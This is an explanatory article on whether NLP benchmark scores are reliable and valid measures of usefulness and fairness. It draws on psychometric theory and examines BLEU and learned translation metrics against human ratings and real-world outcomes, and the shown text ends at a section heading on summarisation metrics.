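# Validity and reliability of NLP evaluation metrics: whether benchmark scores reflect usefulness and fairness

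## What reliability and validity mean for a language system's score

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that builds systems to translate, summarise, answer questions, write code and hold conversations. Researchers compare these systems mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a metric, which is a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. One simple metric is accuracy, the percentage of questions a system answers correctly.

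*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces benchmarking to the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had seen too many grand promises about artificial intelligence and began to judge projects by their results on shared problems, with test data that the builders had not seen. Language researchers adopted this practice slowly. *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026) reports that none of the 25 papers from a 1990 conference on language generation contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. By 2010, researchers expected every paper on machine translation or summarisation to report a standard automatic score, and today a new method in machine learning is accepted largely because it beats the previous best score.

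A language system's score can fail in two ways. It may be unreliable, meaning that it changes when someone measures again with other questions or on another day. It may also lack validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its readers think it measures, even if it comes out the same every time. For example, a model might score 90% on a medical exam at every attempt and be of little help to a worried patient. Whether a higher score makes for a more useful and fairer system is a question about validity. The theory for handling that question comes from psychology and educational testing, where people have argued over the meaning of test scores for about a century.

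### Observed scores, true scores and error

Classical test theory, the oldest formal treatment of the subject, starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error

A system's true score is the average it would reach over endless repetitions of the measurement. The error is the difference between a single result and that average. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the example of measuring a person's height with a ruler. Each measurement is slightly off because of the ruler's angle, the spacing of its marks or careless reading. If the errors are random and centre on zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height.

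The error in a language system's score has several sources. The questions in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set that its makers could have used (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring what Matters*), so a different sample would have given a different score. Language models often choose each next word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Small changes in the wording of a prompt also change the answers. Where people grade the outputs, some panels will be stricter than others.

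Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences between systems:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

At 1, every difference between two scores is a real difference. At 0, the scores are noise.

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error of that percentage is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. This is the typical distance between the model's score and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, which gives a range of 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

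Suppose a rival model gets 83%. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the 3-point gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and chance could easily produce it. But both models answered the same 500 questions, so their answers can be compared one by one. Suppose they differ on only 45 questions, with the rival right on 30 and the first model right on 15. The standard error then falls to about 1.3 points, and a 3-point gap is more than chance would usually give. The same two percentages can therefore be weak or fairly good evidence of a real difference, depending on how many questions only one model gets right, which a table of scores doesn't show.

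An error of 1.8 points also matters more when the models being compared are close in ability. Across a wide field of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, reliability is 64 ÷ (64 + 3.2), or about 0.95. Among a few leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, reliability on the same questions drops to 4 ÷ (4 + 3.2), or about 0.56. These figures are rough because all the models answer the same questions, so a hard set lowers their scores together and changes their order less than independent errors would. A benchmark that easily separates weak models from strong ones may still rank the strongest poorly.

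Random error also hides relations between scores and the world. Suppose researchers want to know whether benchmark scores go together with an external criterion, that is, an outcome recorded outside the benchmark, such as how often people finish a task with each model's help. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

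The errors widen the spread of each measure without making the two more likely to move together, so the correlation shrinks by a factor equal to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Psychologists call this attenuation. Outcomes for users are usually noisy, because people differ and a study can include only a limited number of them per model. With a reliability of 0.95 for the benchmark and 0.50 for the outcome, the factor is √0.475, or about 0.69. Even a perfect relation would then appear as a correlation of at most 0.69, and an observed correlation of 0.40 would correspond to 0.40 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.58, between the true quantities. A perfectly reliable benchmark would raise the maximum only to 0.71, while an outcome measure with a reliability of 0.80 would raise it to 0.87, so in this example adding users would help more than adding questions.

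The correction does not justify explaining away a weak result, because it requires good estimates of both reliabilities and magnifies chance error along with the correlation. With only ten models, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a correlation anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.8, and dividing by 0.69 does not narrow that range.

### Why a reliable score can still be wrong

The arithmetic so far covers only errors that average out. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on the use of language models as graders, assigns random errors, which make repeated measurements disagree, to reliability. It assigns systematic errors, which don't average out, to validity. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate a systematic error by replacing the ruler with the heights that people give on dating websites. Men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. The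 average of a million such profiles would be extremely stable but too high, and more so for men.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) sorts systematic errors into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the quality it should measure. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores also depend on something else. For example, a history exam written in difficult prose partly measures reading, so poor readers get history marks that are too low. Stray clues in the questions have the opposite effect, letting some people answer correctly without the knowledge being tested. Such irrelevant variance is reliable, since a poor reader will also do badly on a second sitting.

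Reiter cites 2026 work by Asadi and colleagues in which language models reached very high benchmark scores even when the researchers withheld the input data that the questions were about. The models picked up on subtle clues in the wording. A second run would presumably yield high scores again, and averaging more runs would only make the misleading score more precise.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. One of their examples comes from a 1930s study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and also took a word-association test of the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy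 had a reliability of 0.82. They correlated 0.74 with the classmates' ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. So the ratings mostly reflected something about being rated by classmates, perhaps popularity, and very little that the other method could confirm as courtesy. Similarly, when two multiple-choice benchmarks agree closely, skill at multiple choice could account for part of the agreement.

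Reliability therefore limits how valid a score can be but does not guarantee any validity. Under the attenuation formula, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a score that is pure noise predicts nothing. A score with a reliability of 0.95 could have a correlation of up to 0.97 with an outcome, or none at all. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), which discusses tests for social bias in language systems, adds a practical reason to find out whether a measure lacks reliability or validity. An unreliable measure may rest on a sound idea of the bias and need only better execution, while a reliable but invalid measure may work well for a different bias than its makers intended.

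### Kinds of evidence for validity

A construct is a quality that a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as translation quality, reasoning or fairness. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Researchers argue for it using several kinds of evidence.

Jacobs and Wallach illustrate several kinds of validity with a case from American health care that Obermeyer and colleagues had investigated. Hospitals and insurers used statistical models to pick patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The construct was a patient's need for care, but the models predicted the future cost of that patient's care. Content validity concerns whether a measure covers all of the construct and nothing else. Cost is weak in this respect because it depends on a person's access to care as well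 as on health. Discriminant validity requires that a measure not vary with things unrelated to the construct, or vary in the wrong direction with things related to it. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, although known disparities in health would suggest the opposite pattern. Predictive validity concerns how well a measure predicts relevant outcomes that it does not include. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in how ill they were, so even perfectly accurate predictions of cost would leave sick people out of the programme.

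Much of the criticism of language benchmarks concerns their content. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task. As Freiesleben and Zezulka summarise the argument, many benchmarks of general language ability, including the widely used SuperGLUE, fail that condition. A set of English sentences with German translations can represent English-to-German translation fairly well, but it is much harder to say what a sample of "understanding language" in general would contain, or what a given sample has left out.

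Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. This agreement is good evidence only if there are independent reasons to trust the other measures and they do not share the same flaw. Shared flaws are a real concern for benchmarks because 42.6% of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew at least some of their material from earlier benchmarks.

Criterion validity bears most directly on usefulness. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe how to assess it by giving the test, obtaining an independent measure of the outcome for the same subjects, and computing the correlation. An employer has no interest in how well a worker handles wooden blocks unless the block test predicts something that matters on the job. They also warn that the criterion may be no better than the test. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates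 a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is hardly firmer evidence than the test it was supposed to check. A test can also come to be trusted more than its criterion. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot, but later they trusted the thermometer over the hand. So when a benchmark and a user outcome disagree, the benchmark is not necessarily wrong, because users' votes, completed tasks and accepted code each have errors of their own.

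Incremental validity is what a score predicts beyond a simpler measure. Suppose that across models, benchmark scores correlate 0.60 with a user outcome, release dates correlate 0.55 with the same outcome, and scores and dates correlate 0.90 with each other because newer models score higher on almost everything. The benchmark alone accounts for 36% of the variation in the outcome, and the release date alone accounts for 30%. Adding the benchmark to the release date raises the total by only about 6 points, so someone who picked the newest model would lose little.

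Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity, a view that remains disputed. If a score leads to bad decisions because the test left out something important, the measurement is defective. But Messick called it a problem of social policy when people act unwisely on a score that correctly describes a difference.

### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists disagree about what all this evidence is evidence of. The dispute matters for language systems because the accounts set different burdens of proof.

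Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of expected relations, which they called a nomological network. In their hypothetical example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test could measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits a theory of anxiety and counts against the interpretation that the test measures ambition.

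Messick, and after him the measurement theorist Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test rather than of the test itself. The professional standards of the American testing associations do the same, defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Validation then has four steps, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt to benchmarks: state the conclusion, list the assumptions that would make it follow from the score, collect evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They argue that a score on its own supports only a modest conclusion about how well a model would do on further questions from the same source, and that any broader conclusion needs extra assumptions. Even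 the modest conclusion requires enough questions, and they must be independent of the models and randomly sampled from a stable source.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects both approaches as too concerned with meaning and correlation. It holds that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This account is the simplest and the most demanding. Under it, a reasoning benchmark is valid for a language model only if there is a reasoning ability inside the model that produces its answers.

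*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the three accounts as applied to large language models (LLMs) and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. Research into the inner mechanisms of these models has so far mostly found parts that handle narrow matters, such as particular places or simple addition, which is weak evidence for an inner faculty of reasoning. Messick and Kane's approach does not depend on finding such a faculty, but it offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. A network helps by linking reasoning to other abilities. Theories of human ability predict, for example, that reasoning goes together with working memory, so if a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, something is wrong. Borsboom objects that correlations cannot establish a cause, and Freiesleben replies that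 if a cause exists, the correlations should at least be there. The paper concedes a harder problem, which is that a mismatch does not show whether the benchmark is bad or the theory is wrong, and the theory describes human minds.

Messick and Kane's approach seems better suited to the question of usefulness, since the conclusion drawn from the score is about use. A buyer can often judge which of two models will help customers more without needing to know whether either model reasons. Freiesleben allows for using the two approaches for different questions, and expects the network account to need ideas from Messick and Kane's tradition to address the legal and ethical implications of scores.

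### Four claims behind "higher is better"

The belief that higher scores mean greater utility, in the sense of benefit to the people who use a system or are affected by it, includes at least four separate claims. Each can be true or false regardless of the others, so each needs its own evidence.

The level claim is that a system's score equals its success rate in real use, so a system that scores 80% on the test completes 80% of real tasks. It is the easiest claim to disprove. If every model does 30 points worse with real users than on the benchmark, the level claim is false, but someone who used the benchmark only to choose a model would still choose correctly.

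That choice relies on the order claim, that the system with the higher score is more useful. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has defended benchmarks on this ground, arguing that rankings can hold up even when the scores do not.

The gain claim holds that a rise in score brings a matching rise in utility. It can fail even when scores rank systems correctly by usefulness. For example, users' success might rise with the score up to 85% and then level off because the obstacle is now how people phrase their questions. Developers can also raise a score in ways that don't help users. Bean and colleagues note that when many groups work on one popular benchmark, they come to favour techniques that suit that particular task, and test questions end up in training data. A correlation between scores and usefulness across last year's models is then weak evidence that another ten points will bring a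 matching gain in usefulness.

The last claim, the distribution claim, is that a good average means good service for every group of users. Suppose a system handles 95% of requests well for four-fifths of its users and 70% for the remaining fifth, for an average of 90%. If a new version reaches 99% for the majority but drops to 64% for the minority, the average rises to 92%. A leaderboard would then show an improvement even though the system got worse for one user in five.

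*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses economics to show why the incentives of a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, need not match the interests of practitioners. It treats both as consumers of models and compares the utility each would gain. A leaderboard's utility is a step function of accuracy, because a more accurate model adds nothing unless it overtakes another in the ranking. A practitioner's utility rises smoothly with accuracy, because any improvement is useful. It also depends on the model's size, speed, energy use, ability to handle unfamiliar or hostile input, and whether it works equally well for all groups, none of which affects the ranking on most leaderboards.

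Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a task on which a simple word-counting model reaches 78%, an older neural network 81% and the best large model 92%. A small, fast model at 85% might suit many companies best, but it would not top the leaderboard, so few researchers have a reason to build it. Some still build such models because low cost is valuable in itself. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the BERT language model, was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of BERT's measured language understanding. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require figures for cost, speed and performance on the worst-served group, so that each user can rank the models by their own priorities.

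The argument is theoretical, with no measurements of actual users, and it rests on the large assumption that, other things being equal, a more accurate model is never less useful. It does not address whether accuracy on the benchmark matches accuracy in the user's own work. If it doesn't, even a leaderboard with complete figures on cost and fairness would be using the wrong measure of accuracy.

### Studies that can test the claims

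Testing any of these four claims requires data from outside the benchmark. Reiter lists randomized controlled trials, A/B tests (a company shows two versions of a product to different users at random), before-and-after comparisons and observational studies as options.

| Design | What researchers do | Claims it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across models | Score many models on the benchmark and record an external outcome for each | Order; also level, if score and outcome share a unit | Few models, and newer ones tend to be better at everything |
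| Randomized user study | Assign people by lot to different models, or to none, and set them the same task | Order and gain; distribution, with enough people from each group | Invented tasks and short sessions |
| Natural experiment | Compare outcomes around a change they did not arrange, such as a provider replacing one model with another | Gain | Other things may have changed at the same time |
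| Field trial | Assign models by lot within people's ordinary work and record the results that matter there | All four, if large enough | Slow and expensive; the models may be outdated by the end |

Correlation across models is by far the cheapest design and the most vulnerable to confounding by release date. A randomized study avoids this problem because the people who get the better-scoring model do not differ systematically from the others. But it usually compares only two or three models, so it can more easily refute a claim about those models than establish a rule for all models.

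Researchers often offer little or no evidence of these kinds. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading machine learning and NLP conferences, and had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the 445 papers. That figure is generous, since it includes papers in which researchers merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most papers a reader cannot tell whether a gap of 3 points is due to sampling chance. The review's percentages are approximate, because when two experts coded the same paper,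 their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

Evidence about effects on users is scarcer still. In a 2025 survey, Reiter found very little evaluation of real-world impact in NLP research, meaning how using a system changes the outcomes an organisation cares about. Randomized controlled trials are very rare in the field. Trials of language systems are now appearing in medicine, and their results sometimes differ from those of the usual NLP evaluation. Reiter partly blames a research culture in which people feel pressure to publish many papers and reviewers often show limited interest in whether a metric is valid.

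The same drop-off appears within single applications. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviewed 421 studies that applied NLP to students' evaluations of their teachers. In 258 of them (61.3%), the researchers at least demonstrated output that a teacher or university might use, and in 49 (11.6% of the total), they also had an intended user evaluate it.

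## BLEU and the quality of machine translation

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), a metric for machine translation, in 2002. It measures how much of a system's output also appears, word for word, in a human translation, called the reference. BLEU runs in seconds and needs no human raters, and it became the field's standard. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) cites a count in which 98.8% of machine translation papers used it. BLEU is well suited to a test of validity because the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has long collected human ratings of competing systems, which anyone can compare with the BLEU scores.

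### How BLEU works

Suppose the reference is "the doctor told him not to take the tablets before breakfast", and two systems produce these translations:

- System A: "the doctor said he must not take the tablets before breakfast"
- System B: "the doctor told him to take the tablets before breakfast"

A is a good translation. B lacks a single word of the reference, and gives the patient the opposite instruction.

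BLEU first splits each text into tokens, which here are words, and lists the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. For each n, it computes a precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram can count as a match only as many times as it appears in the reference, a rule called clipping. If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping reduces the single-word precision of the output "the the the the" from 4/4 to 2/4.

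BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product. Precision alone would favour very short outputs made up of words likely to match the reference, so BLEU applies a brevity penalty. For an output of c words and a reference of r words, the penalty is e^(1 − r/c) if c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise.

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

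| | System A (correct) | System B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 8/11 | 10/10 |
| Two-word runs | 5/10 | 8/9 |
| Three-word runs | 3/9 | 6/8 |
| Four-word runs | 2/8 | 4/7 |
| Geometric mean | 0.417 | 0.786 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.905 |
| BLEU (× 100) | 41.7 | 71.1 |

The wrong translation, B, scores almost 30 points higher. "Said he must not" means the same as "told him not to" but breaks up the runs of matching words, while omitting "not" removes only a few of those runs from B.

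Looking at a single sentence exaggerates the problem. BLEU scores a whole test set by adding up the matches from all the sentences before computing the four n-gram precisions. If no system is especially prone to paraphrase or to dropping negations, the resulting scoring errors partly cancel out.

### What moves a BLEU score

Running the same BLEU program twice on the same files gives the same score, so in this narrow sense BLEU is more reliable than human judges. But the score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the translation system.

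One of them is tokenisation, the rule for splitting text into words. If both A and the reference end in a full stop, and the program treats the stop as a separate token, A gains a match at every length and its score rises from 41.7 to 48.3. If the stop stays attached to "breakfast", the score remains 41.7. The effect is smaller over a full test set, but *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Matt Post, 2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between commonly used settings. Post released a standard program, sacreBLEU, to remove this variation. sacreBLEU still needs different settings for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) specifies. Kocmi and colleagues also cite a finding that almost 40% of machine translation papers from 2020 copied scores from earlier papers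 without recalculating them. Some of the improvements reported in such papers could be differences in punctuation handling.

The choice of reference matters more. Suppose a second translator had written "the doctor said he should not take the pills before breakfast". Against this reference alone, A scores 37.8 and B scores 0, because B no longer shares any three-word run with it. The ranking reverses although neither output has changed. Papineni's team designed BLEU to use several references, which would reduce such effects, but Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) note in *Tangled up in BLEU* that researchers in recent years have used only one.

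That one reference may also be poor. In the 2025 WMT competition, raters judged the human references alongside the machine outputs and ranked the English–Russian reference between 9th and 11th out of 19. Lavie and colleagues found that BLEU's agreement with raters about the systems was 0.15 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) for language pairs with mediocre references than for pairs with excellent ones.

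Finally, the choice of test sentences adds sampling error. Researchers estimate it by repeatedly drawing random sentences from the test set, allowing repeats, and counting how often the better-scoring system stays ahead. Across 14 language pairs in 2025, a BLEU gap of 0.87 points gave an 80% chance of passing such a test. The test checks only whether the gap would reappear on similar sentences, not whether a reader would notice it.

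### Correlation with human ratings

Researchers compare BLEU scores with human ratings at two levels. Each data point is a translation system's BLEU score and average rating on a test set in a system-level comparison, and the score and rating of one translated sentence in a sentence-level comparison. System-level correlations are nearly always higher because averaging reduces random error. If a metric's error on one sentence has a standard deviation of 20 points, the error in the difference between two systems' scores has a standard deviation of about 28 points on one sentence, but only about 0.9 points when averaged over 1,000 sentences. A true difference of 2 points would be hidden in the first case and usually detectable in the second. A metric can therefore rank systems well and still be useless for deciding whether to trust a particular translation.

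*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Its thresholds come from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a substitute, such as the amount of virus in the blood, instead of an outcome patients care about, such as living longer. German health assessors take a substitute seriously only if its correlation with the real outcome is at least 0.70, and they consider 0.85 or more high. For machine translation, most system-level correlations were at least 0.70, but sentence-level correlations were poor. For systems that generate text from data, correlations were poor at both levels.

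BLEU's correlation with human judgments varied widely around these averages. Reiter listed ten years of WMT results for news translation between English and German, a setting that barely changed. For German to English, the correlation was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English to German, it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Mathur and colleagues suggest that rule-based systems, which linguists programmed by hand and which tended to get low BLEU scores, explain some of the weak early results. If so, BLEU was measuring similarity to a certain style of machine output as well as quality. A researcher with a new type of system could not have known beforehand whether BLEU would correlate well with human judgments that year.

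High correlations may also be misleading. Mathur and colleagues found that a few very bad systems produced much of the agreement in the 2019 WMT results. If nine systems have uncorrelated BLEU scores and human ratings, and a tenth is d standard deviations below their average on both, the correlation across all ten is d² ÷ (10 + d²). With d = 6, the correlation is 0.78, which passes the medical threshold even though BLEU only separates the one terrible system from the rest.

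Mathur and colleagues identified such outliers by measuring each system's distance from the median human rating. Removing two of the 22 English–German systems lowered BLEU's correlation with human ratings from 0.97 to 0.81. For English–Kazakh, removing two of 11 lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58. The correlation for another metric, YiSi-2, fell from 0.92 to −0.01 on English–German. The lower figures are the relevant ones for researchers who improve good systems, because they rarely need help recognising a terrible one.

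Researchers had worried that metrics fail on the best systems. Mathur and colleagues tested this by sliding a window of four systems along the ranking. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was perfect (1) across the systems ranked second to fifth, but perfectly negative (−1) across the top four. This swing showed that correlations among a few leading systems of similar quality are unreliable, so the study could not confirm that BLEU gets worse as translation gets better.

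### Choosing between two systems

A developer usually wants to know which of two systems is better (the order claim) and whether the difference is large enough to matter (part of the gain claim). Here, both claims concern rated quality, not benefit to users. Mathur and colleagues compared 1,362 pairs of systems. When BLEU showed a statistically significant lead of less than 3 points, human ratings did not differ significantly in more than half of the pairs. For leads of 3 to 5 points, the share was still about a quarter. Papers typically reported gains of 1 or 2 points. Some of these gains may have been real but too small to detect with the available ratings. Each system had at least 1,500 ratings, however, so a gain they failed to detect is unlikely to be large.

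Kocmi and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of translations from 4,380 systems. Between 2018 and 2021, Microsoft paid bilingual raters to score the translations from 0 to 100 without seeing the reference translation. The researchers took pairs of systems and counted how often each metric scored the raters' preferred system higher. BLEU did so in 74.6% of 3,344 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance, but many of those pairs were nearly tied. On the 1,717 pairs with a statistically significant difference in ratings, BLEU agreed with the raters 88.2% of the time. COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, agreed 96.5% of the time, so BLEU made more than three times as many mistakes. In half of BLEU's 203 mistakes, the lower-rated system led by at least 1.3 BLEU points, a margin that many researchers had treated as safe. BLEU's accuracy fell to 61.5% on parliamentary discussions,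 though there were only 78 such pairs.

A later study by Kocmi and others, *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), estimated how large a difference in each metric must be before people are likely to agree with it. It used the same accuracy measure on a larger private collection of ratings. This approach avoids a weakness of significance tests, in which even a trivial gap becomes significant if the test set is large enough. In the WMT results of 2025, for example, a lead of 0.87 BLEU points would probably survive resampling, but a lead of 3.0 points was necessary for an 80% chance that raters would also find a significant difference in the same direction. A lead between those two figures is a reliable difference in BLEU but doubtful evidence of better translation.

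BLEU's defenders can reply that Papineni's team designed it to help developers quickly "weed out bad ideas from good ideas" without waiting for raters, not to settle such questions. A developer who compares two versions of the same system on the same test set with the same settings avoids many of the problems above, since both versions probably paraphrase about equally often. Reiter accepts this use and objects only to BLEU as the main evidence in a published paper.

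Microsoft's data give the defence only limited support, because the company's developers had used BLEU to decide which new versions of their systems to send to raters. Kocmi and colleagues separated comparisons between successive versions of Microsoft's own systems from comparisons with outside systems. BLEU agreed with raters on 99.4% of 161 internal pairs but only 90.7% of 246 external ones, while COMET scored about 98% on both. Versions that lost BLEU points never reached the raters, even if the raters would have preferred them, so BLEU's agreement on the internal pairs is high partly because its possible mistakes are missing from the data. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that Microsoft probably rejected better models because of BLEU, but admit that the evidence is indirect, as nobody went back to rate the rejected versions. The internal pairs may also have been easy, since almost every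 metric did well on them.

### Learned metrics and the latest WMT results

COMET is one of the newer learned metrics. A neural network already trained on text in many languages converts the source sentence, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers. Its developers then train it to predict the ratings people gave translations in earlier WMT competitions. Unlike BLEU, COMET can detect that "said he must not" and "told him not to" are close in meaning. By 2021 the case for replacing BLEU with such a metric looked strong.

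In 2025, Lavie and colleagues tested 48 automatic evaluators on about 20 translation systems in each of 16 language pairs. Surprisingly, BLEU ranked the systems better than the 2022 version of COMET. General-purpose language models simply told to grade the translations did best. The table shows these results beside Microsoft's and those from 2026. The 2026 results come from the WMT findings, as reproduced in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent's translation team. The columns cover different systems and languages, so only comparisons within a column are safe. The 2026 column uses a softer form of accuracy, which penalizes a wrong order only slightly when two systems are nearly tied.

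| Metric | Kocmi and colleagues, all pairs | WMT 2025 | WMT 2026 (soft accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74.6% | 76.7% | – |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word fragments) | – | 78.0% | 88.5% |
| chrF (runs of letters instead of words) | 75.6% | 78.3% | 89.0% |
| COMET (2022 version in the WMT columns) | 83.4% | 70.1% | 86.2% |
| Best language model as judge | – | 84.9% | 92.4% |

COMET fell partly because developers had begun to optimise for it. Some systems produce several drafts and keep the one that a learned metric scores highest, and some use such a metric as a reward in training. The WMT organisers warned in their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores could favour systems that choose among drafts in this way. When Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the systems unlikely to have been tuned to a metric, COMET's accuracy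 on the soft measure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at about 0.77. Tuning can therefore explain why COMET fell behind BLEU, but not why it lost its earlier lead. The texts in 2025 were also longer and deliberately difficult, and the languages were more varied than those in COMET's training data.

BLEU may have recovered partly because few developers now optimise for it, which has made it a more independent check. When Microsoft's developers selected models by BLEU, its scores did not reflect improvements that raters would have liked. If so, relying on a metric can make it less valid, and findings about its validity hold only for a limited time.

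In 2025, the organisers included a probe that scores a translation without using the source or the reference, so its score cannot reflect whether the meaning is right. It still reached 0.572 at the system level, higher than the 0.526 reached by COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that uses the source but not the reference. Metrics also often missed very bad translations, such as Serbian written in the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator could identify translations that raters had scored below 10 out of 100, combining the share of these translations it found with the share of flagged translations that were correct. For Serbian, a second human rater achieved 86%, COMET 42% and BLEU 18%.

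Literary translation is even harder to evaluate with automatic metrics. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a review in which word-overlap metrics broadly agreed with experts or readers in only one of seven studies. It also cites other work in which metrics gave higher scores to literal translations of idioms.

Human ratings are not a firm standard either. In *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators with training in English each scored 651 translations between English and Chinese. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also found low agreement among people who marked translation errors in detail. This noise weakens sentence-level correlations between metrics and human ratings. Most of it averages out at the system level, but biases that raters share do not.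 For example, expert annotators who see the whole document can rank systems quite differently from crowd workers who see isolated sentences.

### Ratings and usefulness

A metric's agreement with human raters is evidence that it measures quality as they perceive it. But a translation's usefulness for its purpose can depend on details that barely affect a rating or a BLEU score. *Hy-MT3* gives the example of video game text, where one broken formatting tag in a translated line can crash the game.

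Only one of the 34 papers in Reiter's review correlated system-level BLEU scores with people's success at a task. Every correlation in that paper was below 0.70 or negative, and it concerned generated descriptions rather than translation. None of the 34 papers measured effects on real users.

*Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe et al., 2023) tested whether sentence-level scores predict success in a later task. The researchers translated users' sentences into English and passed them to programs that tracked requests in a dialogue, answered questions or turned questions into database queries. They used only cases in which the program succeeded with the original English version, so that a failure could reasonably be attributed to the translation. They then checked whether the translations that caused failures had received low scores. All the metrics, including chrF and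 COMET, had a negligible correlation with success. The learned metrics' scores also had no defined range, so a user could not tell what score a translation needed to be good enough.

This is strong evidence against using a score to decide whether a particular translation is safe to use. It is weaker evidence against the claim that scores rank systems correctly, because a metric that fails on single sentences may still identify the better of two systems over thousands. In addition, the users in the experiment were programs, which can fail because of one mistranslated name that a person would work out from context.

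BLEU is even less valid as a measure of absolute translation quality. A score of 40 does not mean that 40% of the sentences are correct or that 40% of readers are satisfied, and a flawless paraphrase can score 40. Scores from different languages or test sets are not comparable.

The best evidence that gains in BLEU reflect gains in usefulness comes from trade. In 2014 eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own system for translating searches and listing titles between English and Spanish. On a sample of titles, the change raised BLEU from about 41 to 45, and the share of translations that language experts accepted from about 82% to 90%. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu (2019) compared American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with exports to countries that the change did not affect, and estimated that the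 change increased exports on the platform by 10.9%. The effect was larger where a language barrier would matter most, such as for listings with longer titles and for less experienced buyers.

A gain of about four BLEU points accompanied a large benefit to buyers and sellers. The gain exceeded the three points at which raters usually notice a difference, and was much larger than those in a typical paper. But this was one upgrade on one website, so we cannot tell from it how much trade each BLEU point is worth, or whether four more points would have had the same effect. The experts' acceptance rate rose at the same time and would have predicted the benefit just as well.

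## Automatic scores for summaries, and language models as judges

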